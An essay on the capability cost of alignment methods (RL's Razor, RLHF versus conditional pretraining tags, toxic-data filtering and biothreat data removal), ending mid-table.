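On-policy reinforcement learning, such as PPO, trains a model on its own answers rather than on answers from another source. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this keeps the model close to where it started, and that it forgets less as a result.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. For each skill, they compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, under dozens of settings. Stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the supervised answers for maths and chemistry. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and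 HumanEval.

As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised tuning reached similar accuracy on the new skill only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small improvement from supervised tuning came with a large drop on the old benchmarks.

For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer, A, with probability 0.4, another correct answer, B, with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in proportion, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the model is instead trained on supervised data that contain only B, it has to put all its probability on B, and the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Both models are now always right, but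 the supervised model's divergence is more than three times as large.

The general version is an optimization problem:

$$q^*=\arg\min_q D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]=1$$

Here $p$ is the starting distribution, $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the condition means that every answer must be correct. The solution, $q^*$, is $p$ with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct model nearest the starting model. Real neural networks don't satisfy all the assumptions, so the proof explains why training tends toward that model but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

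Their main empirical finding is that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. They studied this most closely in a toy network that classified images of digits and clothing. A curve fitted to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. (The prediction uses the divergence of the new model from the old, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, while the proof uses the reverse. In the toy network, the reverse version explained 93%.)

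Two further experiments suggest that staying close to the model's existing predictions matters more than using reinforcement learning. In the toy network, the researchers used supervised tuning on the correct labels nearest to those predictions, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. TheQA experiment, on chemistry questions, tested whether reinforcement learning instead protects old skills by making wrong answers less likely. A version that learned only from the model's correct answers did about as well as the full method, while an offline method that used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) includes a similar comparison across several model families and sizes, and also attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own data rather than to a KL penalty.

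The forgetting in *RL's Razor* went beyond answer format. The paper compared each tuned model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, on a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs stay close together. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised tuning.

This helps explain why some recent "safety tax" results were so bad. The answers in DirectRefusal were very different from what the reasoning models would have written.

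One result on model size fits less well with Anthropic's view. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry experiment on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general scores, but those scores fell just as much for the same gain in chemistry.

### From correct answers to human preferences

*RL's Razor* is about reinforcement learning with a simple test of success, such as whether a maths answer is right. Once a model gets every problem right, its reward can't rise any further, so there is no pressure to keep changing. RLHF is different because a reward model for human preferences has no such ceiling. It can always score one acceptable reply a little higher than another, and training will keep pushing the model towards the higher score.

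Bai's team measured how far this can take a model. For much of training, the increase in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence:

$$\Delta r\approx c\,\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Doubling the improvement in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. If forgetting depends on divergence, a lightly trained RLHF model could keep nearly all its abilities while a heavily trained one lost many of them. That may be part of the reason why different teams report different taxes for what is nominally the same method.

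InstructGPT's results fit this theory poorly. PPO is on-policy, yet it caused large losses, so on-policy training isn't enough to prevent them. The theory also implies that staying closer to the starting model should help, but a much stronger KL penalty didn't restore the reading scores. Perhaps the supervised stage had already done some of the damage, or perhaps staying close on customer prompts doesn't guarantee staying close on reading tests.

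*RL's Razor* started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, so it can't show what the first round of alignment did to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether their finding holds for the largest models.

### Mixed post-training hides the answer

Testing a current model before and after all its post-training is a less informative way to measure RLHF's alignment tax than it was in 2022. Post-training then consisted mostly of training on demonstrations and human preferences. It now often includes reinforcement learning on maths and code, with rewards for correct answers, which raises scores on many of the benchmarks that researchers use to measure the tax.

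Suppose a developer trains four versions of the same model and gets these invented scores on a maths test:

| | Without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning on maths | 50 | 46 |
| With reinforcement learning on maths | 70 | 67 |

Preference training lowered the score by 4 points without the maths training and by 3 points with it. The usual before-and-after comparison shows only the overall gain of 17 points, from 50 to 67. A developer who publishes only those two scores could truthfully report that post-training improved the model without knowing how much preference training lowered the score.

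The order of training could also change the result. Maths training after preference training might repair some of the damage, while preference training at the end might undo some of the gains from maths training. Comparing the four versions would therefore measure the tax for only one order.

To isolate preference training's effect on capability, the developer would have to start all four versions from the same pretrained model and give them the same supervised tuning. The two versions with maths training should also get the same problems and the same number of updates. Otherwise, dropping the preference stage might leave more compute for maths, and the comparison would measure the effect of that extra compute instead. A further control with the same number of updates on ordinary text would show whether extra training of any kind does harm.

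Comparisons should also account for the strength of the preference training, because a model that has barely changed will have forgotten little. One solution is to train several versions of a model, varying the strength of the preference training, and plot ability against preference score, much as *RL's Razor* plots old skills against new ones. Two methods can then be compared at the same level of alignment.

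The tests have to suit both kinds of model. RLHF narrows a model's output, and Bai and colleagues warn that a rigid format may accept only answers the tuned model would almost never write. A bare question, on the other hand, can understate an untuned model's ability. Each model should therefore get the same choice of prompts, including some with solved examples, and the same range of sampling settings. They should also have the same limit on answer length, since maths training can teach a model to write longer solutions.

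Finally, the test needs enough questions. At about 75% accuracy, detecting a one-point difference between two models takes roughly 15,000 independent questions if each model answers a separate set. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but a 45-question calculus exam is far too short either way. The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds.

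## Whether the two costs can be compared

Toxicity tags lowered the average GLUE score by 0.7 points in the 2023 experiments, and PPO lowered GPT-3's SQuADv2 score by 20.6 points. These figures don't show that tagging reduces capability less than PPO does, because the experiments differed in almost every other way. In theory, the two methods can produce the same model, in which case the loss of capability would be identical.

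### Two routes to one distribution

For a prompt $x$, RLHF without replay maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior belief, $\pi_0$, on evidence from the reward. The proof is short. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

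$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi)=-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has the same proof for agents that take a series of actions.

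For a tagged model, Bayes' rule gives the distribution directly:

$$p(y\mid x,\text{good})=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)}$$

The two distributions coincide if $\pi_0$ is the same as $p$ and

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

For example, suppose a model is equally likely to give a polite reply and a rude one, and the scorer labels the polite reply "good" 90% of the time and the rude one 9%. Conditioning on "good" makes the polite reply ten times as likely as the rude one. RLHF has the same effect if the polite reply's reward exceeds the rude one's by $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

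If both methods reached this target exactly, they would produce the same model with the same benchmark scores. Any further difference in cost must come from the preference, the training data or the optimization.

### How real training departs from the target

**The preference.** RLHF usually pushes much harder than a tag does. If the reward were $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, the InstructGPT coefficient of $\beta=0.02$ would give

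$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{50}$$

This is like keeping a response only if fifty independent raters all call it good. A response with a 99% chance of being called good by each rater would gain a factor of about 117 over one with a 90% chance, compared with 1.1 under an ordinary tag.

Korbak and colleagues use a fixed threshold to assign each tag, so their tags are also cruder than the formula suggests. The probability of "good" is either 1 or 0, so the ideal tagged model writes ordinary text with the bad segments removed. A sentence that barely passes gets the same tag as a perfectly harmless one, so the tags, unlike an RLHF reward, don't push the model to do better than pass.

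Tags also apply to single sentences or lines, while RLHF normally scores a whole response. Suppose two sentences, A and B, are both harmless, but A leads to an insult half the time and B only 10% of the time. Sentence tags leave the odds between A and B unchanged. A reward that rules out any response with an insult multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.5/0.9, a drop of almost half.

The two methods train on different data. Tags cover the whole pretraining corpus, while the RLHF objective without replay covers only its own prompts. The starting distribution can also differ, since $\pi_0$ for InstructGPT was a model already tuned on contractors' examples.

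Tagged training maximizes likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, while RLHF minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Both divergences are zero at a perfect match, but they penalize imperfect matches differently. Suppose the ideal model solves a type of problem by an unusual method 1% of the time, and the trained model never uses that method but otherwise matches the ideal model. The divergence is infinite in the likelihood direction, but only $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01, in the RLHF direction. RLHF can therefore lose a rare behavior with little penalty.

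In his thesis, Korbak stresses that RLHF amounts to conditioning only "in the limit", and that the strengths and biases of the different training methods are poorly understood. A published value of $\beta$ also doesn't show how far training moved a model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a certain KL divergence.

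### What the published figures measure

| | Toxicity tags (2023) | InstructGPT with PPO (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A separate model without tags | GPT-3 before any tuning |
| Parameters | 124 million | 175 billion |
| Preference | Sentences that a classifier scores as non-toxic | Responses that contractors rank highly |
| Alignment gained | Average toxicity score down from 0.0141 to 0.0011 | Higher ratings from contractors |
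| Compute | A full pretraining run, plus about a third for scoring | Less than 2% of pretraining |
| Test | GLUE, after fine-tuning on each task | Reading and translation, with no fine-tuning |

The amount of alignment is the hardest of these to put on a common scale, because a toxicity score can't be converted into a contractor's rating.

The difference in baselines is another problem for the comparison. RLHF starts from GPT-3, so chance variation in GPT-3's pretraining affects the scores both before and after tuning and mostly cancels out. A tagged model and its untagged baseline are pretrained separately, so chance differences between the two runs remain in the measured cost.

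The tuned model has also had more training than its baseline. Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 before RLHF and 61 after, but would have scored 62 if the same extra compute had been spent on ordinary text. RLHF then improved on the original model by a point but did a point worse than more ordinary training would have. For InstructGPT the extra compute was too small to matter much, but it could matter a lot for developers who use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

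### A normalization that doesn't solve the problem

One way to make losses on different tests comparable is to ask how much of the benefit of pretraining survives. A network with random parameters scored 53.4 on GLUE after fine-tuning, the standard model scored 72.1 and the toxicity-tagged one 71.4. The share of the gain that the tagged model kept is

$$\frac{71.4-53.4}{72.1-53.4}=\frac{18.0}{18.7}\approx 96\%$$

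The privacy-tagged model scored 72.5 and kept 102%. If repeating the pretraining moved the toxicity-tagged model's average by up to a point in either direction, the share it kept would range from 91% to 102%.

The share varies even more across individual tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the tagged model kept 101% of the gain from pretraining. On MRPC, the paraphrase test, it kept 72%, but the random network already scored 72.0 there, so the gain was only 7.6 points. Dividing by the gain makes a small loss look large on tasks where pretraining helped little.

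The same calculation for InstructGPT requires a floor score for SQuADv2. If the floor is zero, the PPO model kept 68% of GPT-3's score (43.7/64.3). The floor could instead be the score of a program that always replies that the passage has no answer. If half the questions were unanswerable, that program would score 50, and the PPO model would have lost more than GPT-3's entire 14.3-point lead over the floor.

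Even with an agreed floor, 96% and 68% wouldn't be comparable, because the GLUE scores were measured after fine-tuning on each task and the SQuADv2 scores were measured without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3 and the PPO model on SQuADv2 before comparing them would be fairer, and would probably close most of the gap.

### Tagging throughout, or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues came closest to testing early and late alignment on equal terms. They took standard models after 1.66 or 2.97 billion tokens of pretraining and switched them to training on the preference for the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 330 million tokens, respectively. Every model was therefore trained on the same 3.32 billion tokens in the same order.

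Training on the preference only late in the run left more unwanted text in the output. On privacy, where lower scores are better, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for training on the preference in only the last half and 0.0023 in only the last tenth. (The paper attaches the last figure to 3.3 billion tokens, which must be a mistake, since that is the whole budget.) The model tagged from the start also leaked only as much after ten rounds of adversarial prompts as a late-tagged model did after one.

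Part of the privacy gap may come from the training settings. The longer late-training run used one-fifth of the pretraining learning rate and twice the batch size, so the model probably changed less per token. On toxicity, the settings for tagged training were the same early and late, and a large gap remained, so the settings can't be the whole explanation. Even the last tenth of the training budget was much more than ordinary fine-tuning used at the time, which was between 0.1% and 1.6%.

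This is good evidence that early tags align a small model better, but it is little evidence about capability. For the late-trained models, the paper reports only the KL divergence from GPT-3, with no GLUE, LAMBADA or HumanEval scores. The comparison also used the same five objectives early and late, and excluded reinforcement learning because the team had dropped those runs as uncompetitive. Reinforcement learning may have been a poor method for this task, or just hard to tune on such small models.

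### Chain of Hindsight

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, compared RLHF with a method related to tagging, using larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on sequences containing a worse answer labelled "Bad" and a better one labelled "Good". The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels, and at test time the developer prompts it with "Good". The data came from human comparisons of answers, dialogues and summaries.

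Human judges preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO-based RLHF by 45.3% to 30.8% on summaries and by 36.9% to 23.4% on dialogue; the rest were ties. Liu and colleagues also tried putting a single feedback label before each answer, which applies tagging during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. On automatic measures, that version scored slightly below RLHF on summaries and also below it on dialogue.

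They then measured the alignment tax on 22 tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt, one, or several:

| Average score | GPT-J | Supervised tuning | Chain of Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
| One example | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
| Several examples | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

Supervised tuning lowered average performance only in the first row, by 0.06 points, and raised it in the last, so there was hardly any tax for Chain of Hindsight to avoid. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that supervised tuning lowered the average and that their own method is less susceptible to the tax.

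Its gains also depend heavily on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, which accounts for about 80% of the gain in the first row and more than 40% in each of the others. WSC is a two-way choice, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the improvement may have little to do with understanding pronouns. The GPT-J scores came from an earlier publication, which may also have introduced small differences.

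The study's table of alignment taxes has no RLHF column, which is the main obstacle to comparing the two costs. It also has no column for the single-label version. Every method in the study used pretraining replay, which could have hidden a tax.

### Matched tests since 2025

Newer studies have better controls but address somewhat different questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond Safe Data*, 2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without safety labels. Each label follows a passage of up to about 100 words and marks it as safe or unsafe, so the model learns to check text it has just read or written. They then did supervised tuning of both models on the same mixture, adding labels for the labelled model.

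Li and colleagues report that their method made attacks less successful while preserving general capability. This is a proper twin comparison at a more useful size than 124 million parameters. But it measures the effect of adding labels to a pipeline that already includes safety tuning, rather than the effect of replacing RLHF with labels.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, replaced the good and bad tags with hundreds of labels for the meaning of the upcoming text. The labels enter through a separate part of the network that the text can't alter. They compared a 412-million-parameter model conditioned on these labels with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained with the same data and recipe. After attacks meant to undo the steering, the conditioned model scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the intended concept, while the ordinary model scored at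 most 0.83.

Castillo and colleagues' benchmark comparison for a 3-billion-parameter version is less controlled. The model scored 35.0% on MMLU and 14.0% on HumanEval, compared with 38.6% and 15.2% for a tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. They attribute the lower scores to repeating the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. That may well be right, but Pythia's training data and architecture also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

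Labelling also took 5–10% of the compute budget, even with so much repetition. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take around half as much compute as the pretraining run.

### A fair experiment

A fair test needs a preference that both methods can use. Toxicity would work, because a classifier can score a web page for it as easily as a model's response. But a reward model for helpful dialogue can't sensibly score a sentence from an encyclopaedia, so the test would not measure how much capability is lost in making a model helpful, which is much of what developers use RLHF for.

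Let $q$ be the classifier's probability that a sentence is toxic. Instead of applying a threshold, the researchers could draw each tag at random, with

$$p(\text{good})=(1-q)^k$$

and run reinforcement learning with $r=\log(1-q)$ and $\beta=1/k$. By the derivation above, both methods then have the same target, and $k$ sets the strength of the preference for both. The reinforcement learning should use passages from the pretraining corpus as prompts and score one sentence at a time, as the tags do. A different classifier should measure the final toxicity, so that neither method profits from the first one's mistakes.

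Five versions of the model would be enough to separate the main causes:

| Version | Pretraining | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No tags | Nothing |
| Tagged | Tags throughout | Nothing |
| Late tags | Tags in the last tenth only | Nothing |
| RLHF | No tags | Reinforcement learning |
| Combined | Tags throughout | Reinforcement learning |

The standard model is the tagged model's untagged counterpart and the starting point for RLHF, so it serves as the baseline for both costs. Comparing the tagged and late-tagged models shows the effect of timing, and comparing the late-tagged and RLHF models shows the effect of the training method. The combined model shows whether the two costs add together. Testing more than one late-tagged version may be worthwhile, because Sam and colleagues found that base models were safest under ordinary sampling when the safety data began partway through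 pretraining.

The comparison should count all the compute each method needs. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scoring the corpus once with a 600-million-parameter classifier, the size Li and colleagues used, adds about 12% to pretraining compute. The RLHF version should get the same extra compute, and a further control should use it to train on more ordinary text. How to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning is itself a research question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for reasoning, concludes that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute.

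The models are easy to compare at equal toxicity because checkpoints from a single RLHF run give a curve of capability against toxicity. Tagging needs a new pretraining run for each value of $k$, so it makes sense to train tagged models at only two or three values and compare each with the point on the RLHF curve that has the same toxicity.

Experiments should also vary model size and training budget. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that the advantage of adding alignment data from the start of pretraining grew from about 2 points to 18 on a test of AI risk as the pretraining budget increased. A single small experiment could therefore miss most of the benefit, and perhaps most of the cost.

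Finally, the pretraining runs need repeating. If a benchmark average varies by chance by about one point from run to run, a one-point difference between tagged and standard models reaches two standard errors only with at least eight runs of each. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 hours for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Scaled down to 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a run would take about 900 H100 hours, so all sixteen together would take fewer H100 hours than one of theirs.

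## Whether keeping undesirable text preserves knowledge

The usual argument for tagging over filtering is that undesirable text contains useful knowledge. How much a model loses without that text depends mostly on whether it can learn the same things from other text. A fact in a rude comment usually also appears in polite text, so a toxicity filter rarely removes every copy, but a filter for a whole subject, such as virology, can remove nearly every copy of a fact in that subject.

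### One flagged sentence under each method

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags the sentence "Any moron knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra," which contains both an insult and a correct fact.

| Method | Effect of training on the word "Canberra" |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Raises its probability |
| Filtering | None, because the text is gone |
| Loss masking | None, but the model can use the word to predict later ones |
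| Reward-weighted regression | Raises its probability, at reduced strength |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers its probability |
| Tagging | Raises its probability at full strength, after a "bad" token |

Loss masking is a compromise between filtering and standard pretraining. It keeps flagged words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. If "Canberra" were flagged, for example, the model could still use it to predict a later sentence about the Australian parliament. Rathi and Radford (2026) used loss masking in experiments on medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

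Reward-weighted regression still lets the model learn the fact, but more slowly. If the classifier gives the sentence a 90% chance of being toxic and $\beta$ is 1, the sentence has a weight of $e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.41, so the model learns the fact from it at about two-fifths of the normal rate.

Unlikelihood training does active harm. The last layer of the network gives each possible next token a score, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Let $z$ be the score for "Canberra" and $p$ its probability. An ordinary sentence trains the model to increase $\log p$, and a flagged one trains it to increase $\log(1-p)$. The pushes on the score are

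$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial z}=-p$$

Once the model knows the fact well and $p$ is 0.9, an ordinary sentence pushes the score up by 0.1 and a flagged one pushes it down by 0.9. One rude mention cancels nine polite ones. If a share $b$ of all mentions are flagged, and the model can't tell the contexts apart, the two pushes balance when

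$$(1-b)(1-p)=\alpha\,b\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, this gives $p=1-b$, so flagging 10% of the mentions would limit the model's confidence in a true fact to 90%. With $\alpha=0.01$, the limit would be about 99.9%. A real model can often tell the contexts apart, and would then mostly learn to avoid "Canberra" after phrases like "any moron knows".

Tagging avoids these problems, but a fact the model learns after a "bad" token may not be available when the developer generates text after a "good" one, because the training objective doesn't require it to carry over. It probably does carry over in most cases, since the network uses the same parameters in both contexts and polite text usually contains the same facts. Transfer is less certain for facts that appear only in flagged text, which are also the main reason to keep that text. Researchers could test this by planting made-up facts only in flagged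 sentences, then asking about them after a "good" token.

Such facts should be rare if the filter is unrelated to their subject. Suppose a filter removes 8% of documents, and a fact appears in three documents that are no more likely than others to be removed. The chance of losing all three is $0.08^3$, or about 1 in 2,000. If the filter targets the fact's subject, the three documents tend to be removed together, and the chance of losing them all could be close to 100%.

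The 2023 experiments by Korbak and colleagues don't settle whether keeping undesirable text preserves knowledge. Filtering and tagging scored nearly the same on prose, and filtering scored better on code. The weighted objectives scored low on the toxicity task, but that may be because they had one-sixteenth as many updates. Later studies removed or added much more specific kinds of text.

### Adding toxic text

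Early research suggested that filtering out toxic text does some harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Welbl and colleagues (2021) as evidence that filtering can lower a dataset's quality and build cultural biases into it. For example, a classifier might flag harmless text about a minority because it contains words that also appear in insults. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Longpre and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at most kinds of question answering.

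Li and colleagues (not the team behind *Beyond Safe Data*) took the opposite approach and added toxic text to a clean dataset. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in steps of 5% up to 25%. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

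The toxic text hardly changed general ability. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%. The researchers also compared models trained on the same total number of tokens, with 4chan posts replacing some of the clean text. MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with no toxic text, 32.8% with 20% toxic text, and 31.4% with 25%.

An increase of 1.6 points is poor evidence that training on 4chan improves a model's knowledge of academic subjects. Surprisingly, though, replacing a fifth of the clean text didn't lower the score. The models may be too small and too briefly trained for the missing web pages to matter. A large model that has learned all the common facts would lose more knowledge without those pages.

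The models learned more about toxicity. They got better at identifying toxic statements, and simple classifiers trained on their internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately. This made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model generates text.

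They explain the result by how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others. A network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Pushing a model's activity by an amount $s$ along one feature's direction $v_i$ also moves it by $s\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$ along another feature's direction $v_j$. With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity moves the other feature, which might be useful, by 8 units. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding data reduced the difference. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore be harder to steer without side effects.

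The table compares models trained on no toxic text with models trained on 10% toxic text. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies, and lower scores mean less toxic output. The last column is the language-modelling loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of ordinary web text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. An increase of 0.05 means the geometric mean of $p$ is about 5% lower.

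| Model | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic text | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

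With weak steering, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic on both tests than the unsteered clean model, and its loss was only 0.05 higher. Strong steering increased the loss by 0.63, equivalent to a rise of nearly 90% in perplexity.

The advantage of toxic training data also depends on the test. On Toxigen, weak steering of the 10% model gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the clean model and did far less damage. On Real Toxicity Prompts, medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model reached similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) at similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), so the toxic text gave almost no benefit at that level of toxicity.

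The same pattern held for direct preference optimization. After tuning, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, compared with 27.5 and 13.0 for the model with 10% toxic text. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73, respectively. With supervised tuning, the toxic text improved scores by only about 2 points on each test.

None of these 4chan posts had tags, so the experiment supports keeping toxic text but provides little evidence about labelling it. Li and colleagues included two tagging methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) as baselines. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each sentence, and the other adds a phrase saying whether the text is toxic. The tagged models had losses of 2.71 and 2.73, compared with 2.60 for the clean model. This difference may not mean that tagging reduces capability, because the loss was measured on web text that presumably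 had no tags, and part of the training budget went on the labels. It is also unclear whether the tagged training data included any 4chan posts.

### Filtering harmful text from an educational corpus

Maini and colleagues provide the most useful benchmark scores on filtering out harmful text. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on the raw data, one only on text with the safest possible score, and two on that safest text plus rewritten versions of the harmful text.

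| Training data | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 42.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% | 77.2% | 57.5% |
| Safest text only | 42.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% | 5.7% | 75.2% | 58.6% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 43.5% | 33.0% | 28.7% | 7.7% | 75.9% | 61.2% |
| Plus refusals and moral education | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 4.7% | 76.3% | 60.6% |

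Filtering lowered the average by only 0.1 points. Three of the nine tests were too hard to be informative. MMLU scores were barely above the 25% expected from guessing, CommonsenseQA scores were about 20% on questions with five options, and no model solved more than 8% of the GSM8K problems. Filtering also made little difference on the other six tests, where the average was 55.3% for both the raw data and the safest text, and 55.7% with rewritten text.

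Maini and colleagues found that training on the safe subset alone lowered the score on TriviaQA, the best test of factual knowledge here, by 0.6 points. This hardly supports their claim that such filtering risks a significant loss of factual coverage. The biggest drop came when they added the rewritten text, which was meant to preserve the facts.

One of the paper's examples suggests a reason for the 2-point difference. The original text is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which gives the place, the year and the number of victims. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The paper prints the opening, which has none of those details. It explains the picture's moral significance much better than the caption does, but would be less useful for training a model to answer trivia questions about Duluth. Rewriting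 may also have displaced other text, and a 2-point difference between single training runs could be partly chance.

The small capability loss from filtering may not carry over to other datasets. Much of the raw data came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. Most of it already had the safest score. A harm filter therefore removes little from this corpus, and the text it removes is less likely to be the only source of any piece of knowledge. The same filter could reduce capability more on unselected web text, or on news and history.

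Classifier errors can also affect what the model learns. When Maini and colleagues tested models for scoring their text, one gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, for reasons that included radiation exposure. They rejected that model, but their final scorer was also strict because they cared most about catching harmful text. Filtering would remove a harmless article after a mistake like this, while tagging would let the model learn from it but also lead the model to associate robotic sunglasses with harm.

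### Removing a whole subject

O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to lack knowledge of biological threats, so they removed related text from the pretraining data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the same size that Tice and colleagues used. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific and instructional text.

Their filter works in two stages:

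1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The keyword search requires little processing, so building and running the whole pipeline took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model. A developer could use the same pipeline to tag documents instead of removing them, which would take much less compute than scoring the whole corpus with a neural network.

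For some of the models, the keyword search alone filtered the pretraining data, and every document it flagged was removed. This filter is crude because its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". On a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. The keyword filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, whereas the two-stage filter with a more tolerant threshold removed 0.9%.

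O'Brien and colleagues measured biothreat knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on dual-use biology. Models can guess many of the answers without knowing any biology, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second version that hides the options and tests whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. Random guessing would score 25% in both versions.

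| Filter in pretraining / final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
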